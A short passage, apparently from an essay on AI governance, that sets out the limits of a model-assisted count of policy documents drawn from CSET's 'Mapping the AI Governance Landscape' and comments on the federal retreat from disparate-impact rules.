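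This is only rough evidence. The collection is a single snapshot from March 2026, so it can't show whether lawmakers' attention to discrimination was rising or falling. The researchers warn that the model tended to overestimate coverage. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared candidate models with human reviewers on only six documents. Counting documents also gives a failed bill the same weight as a law.

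The clearest loss for fairness in American law over this period came when the federal government turned against disparate-impact rules. Its lawyers' arguments for doing so didn't depend on any view about human extinction.
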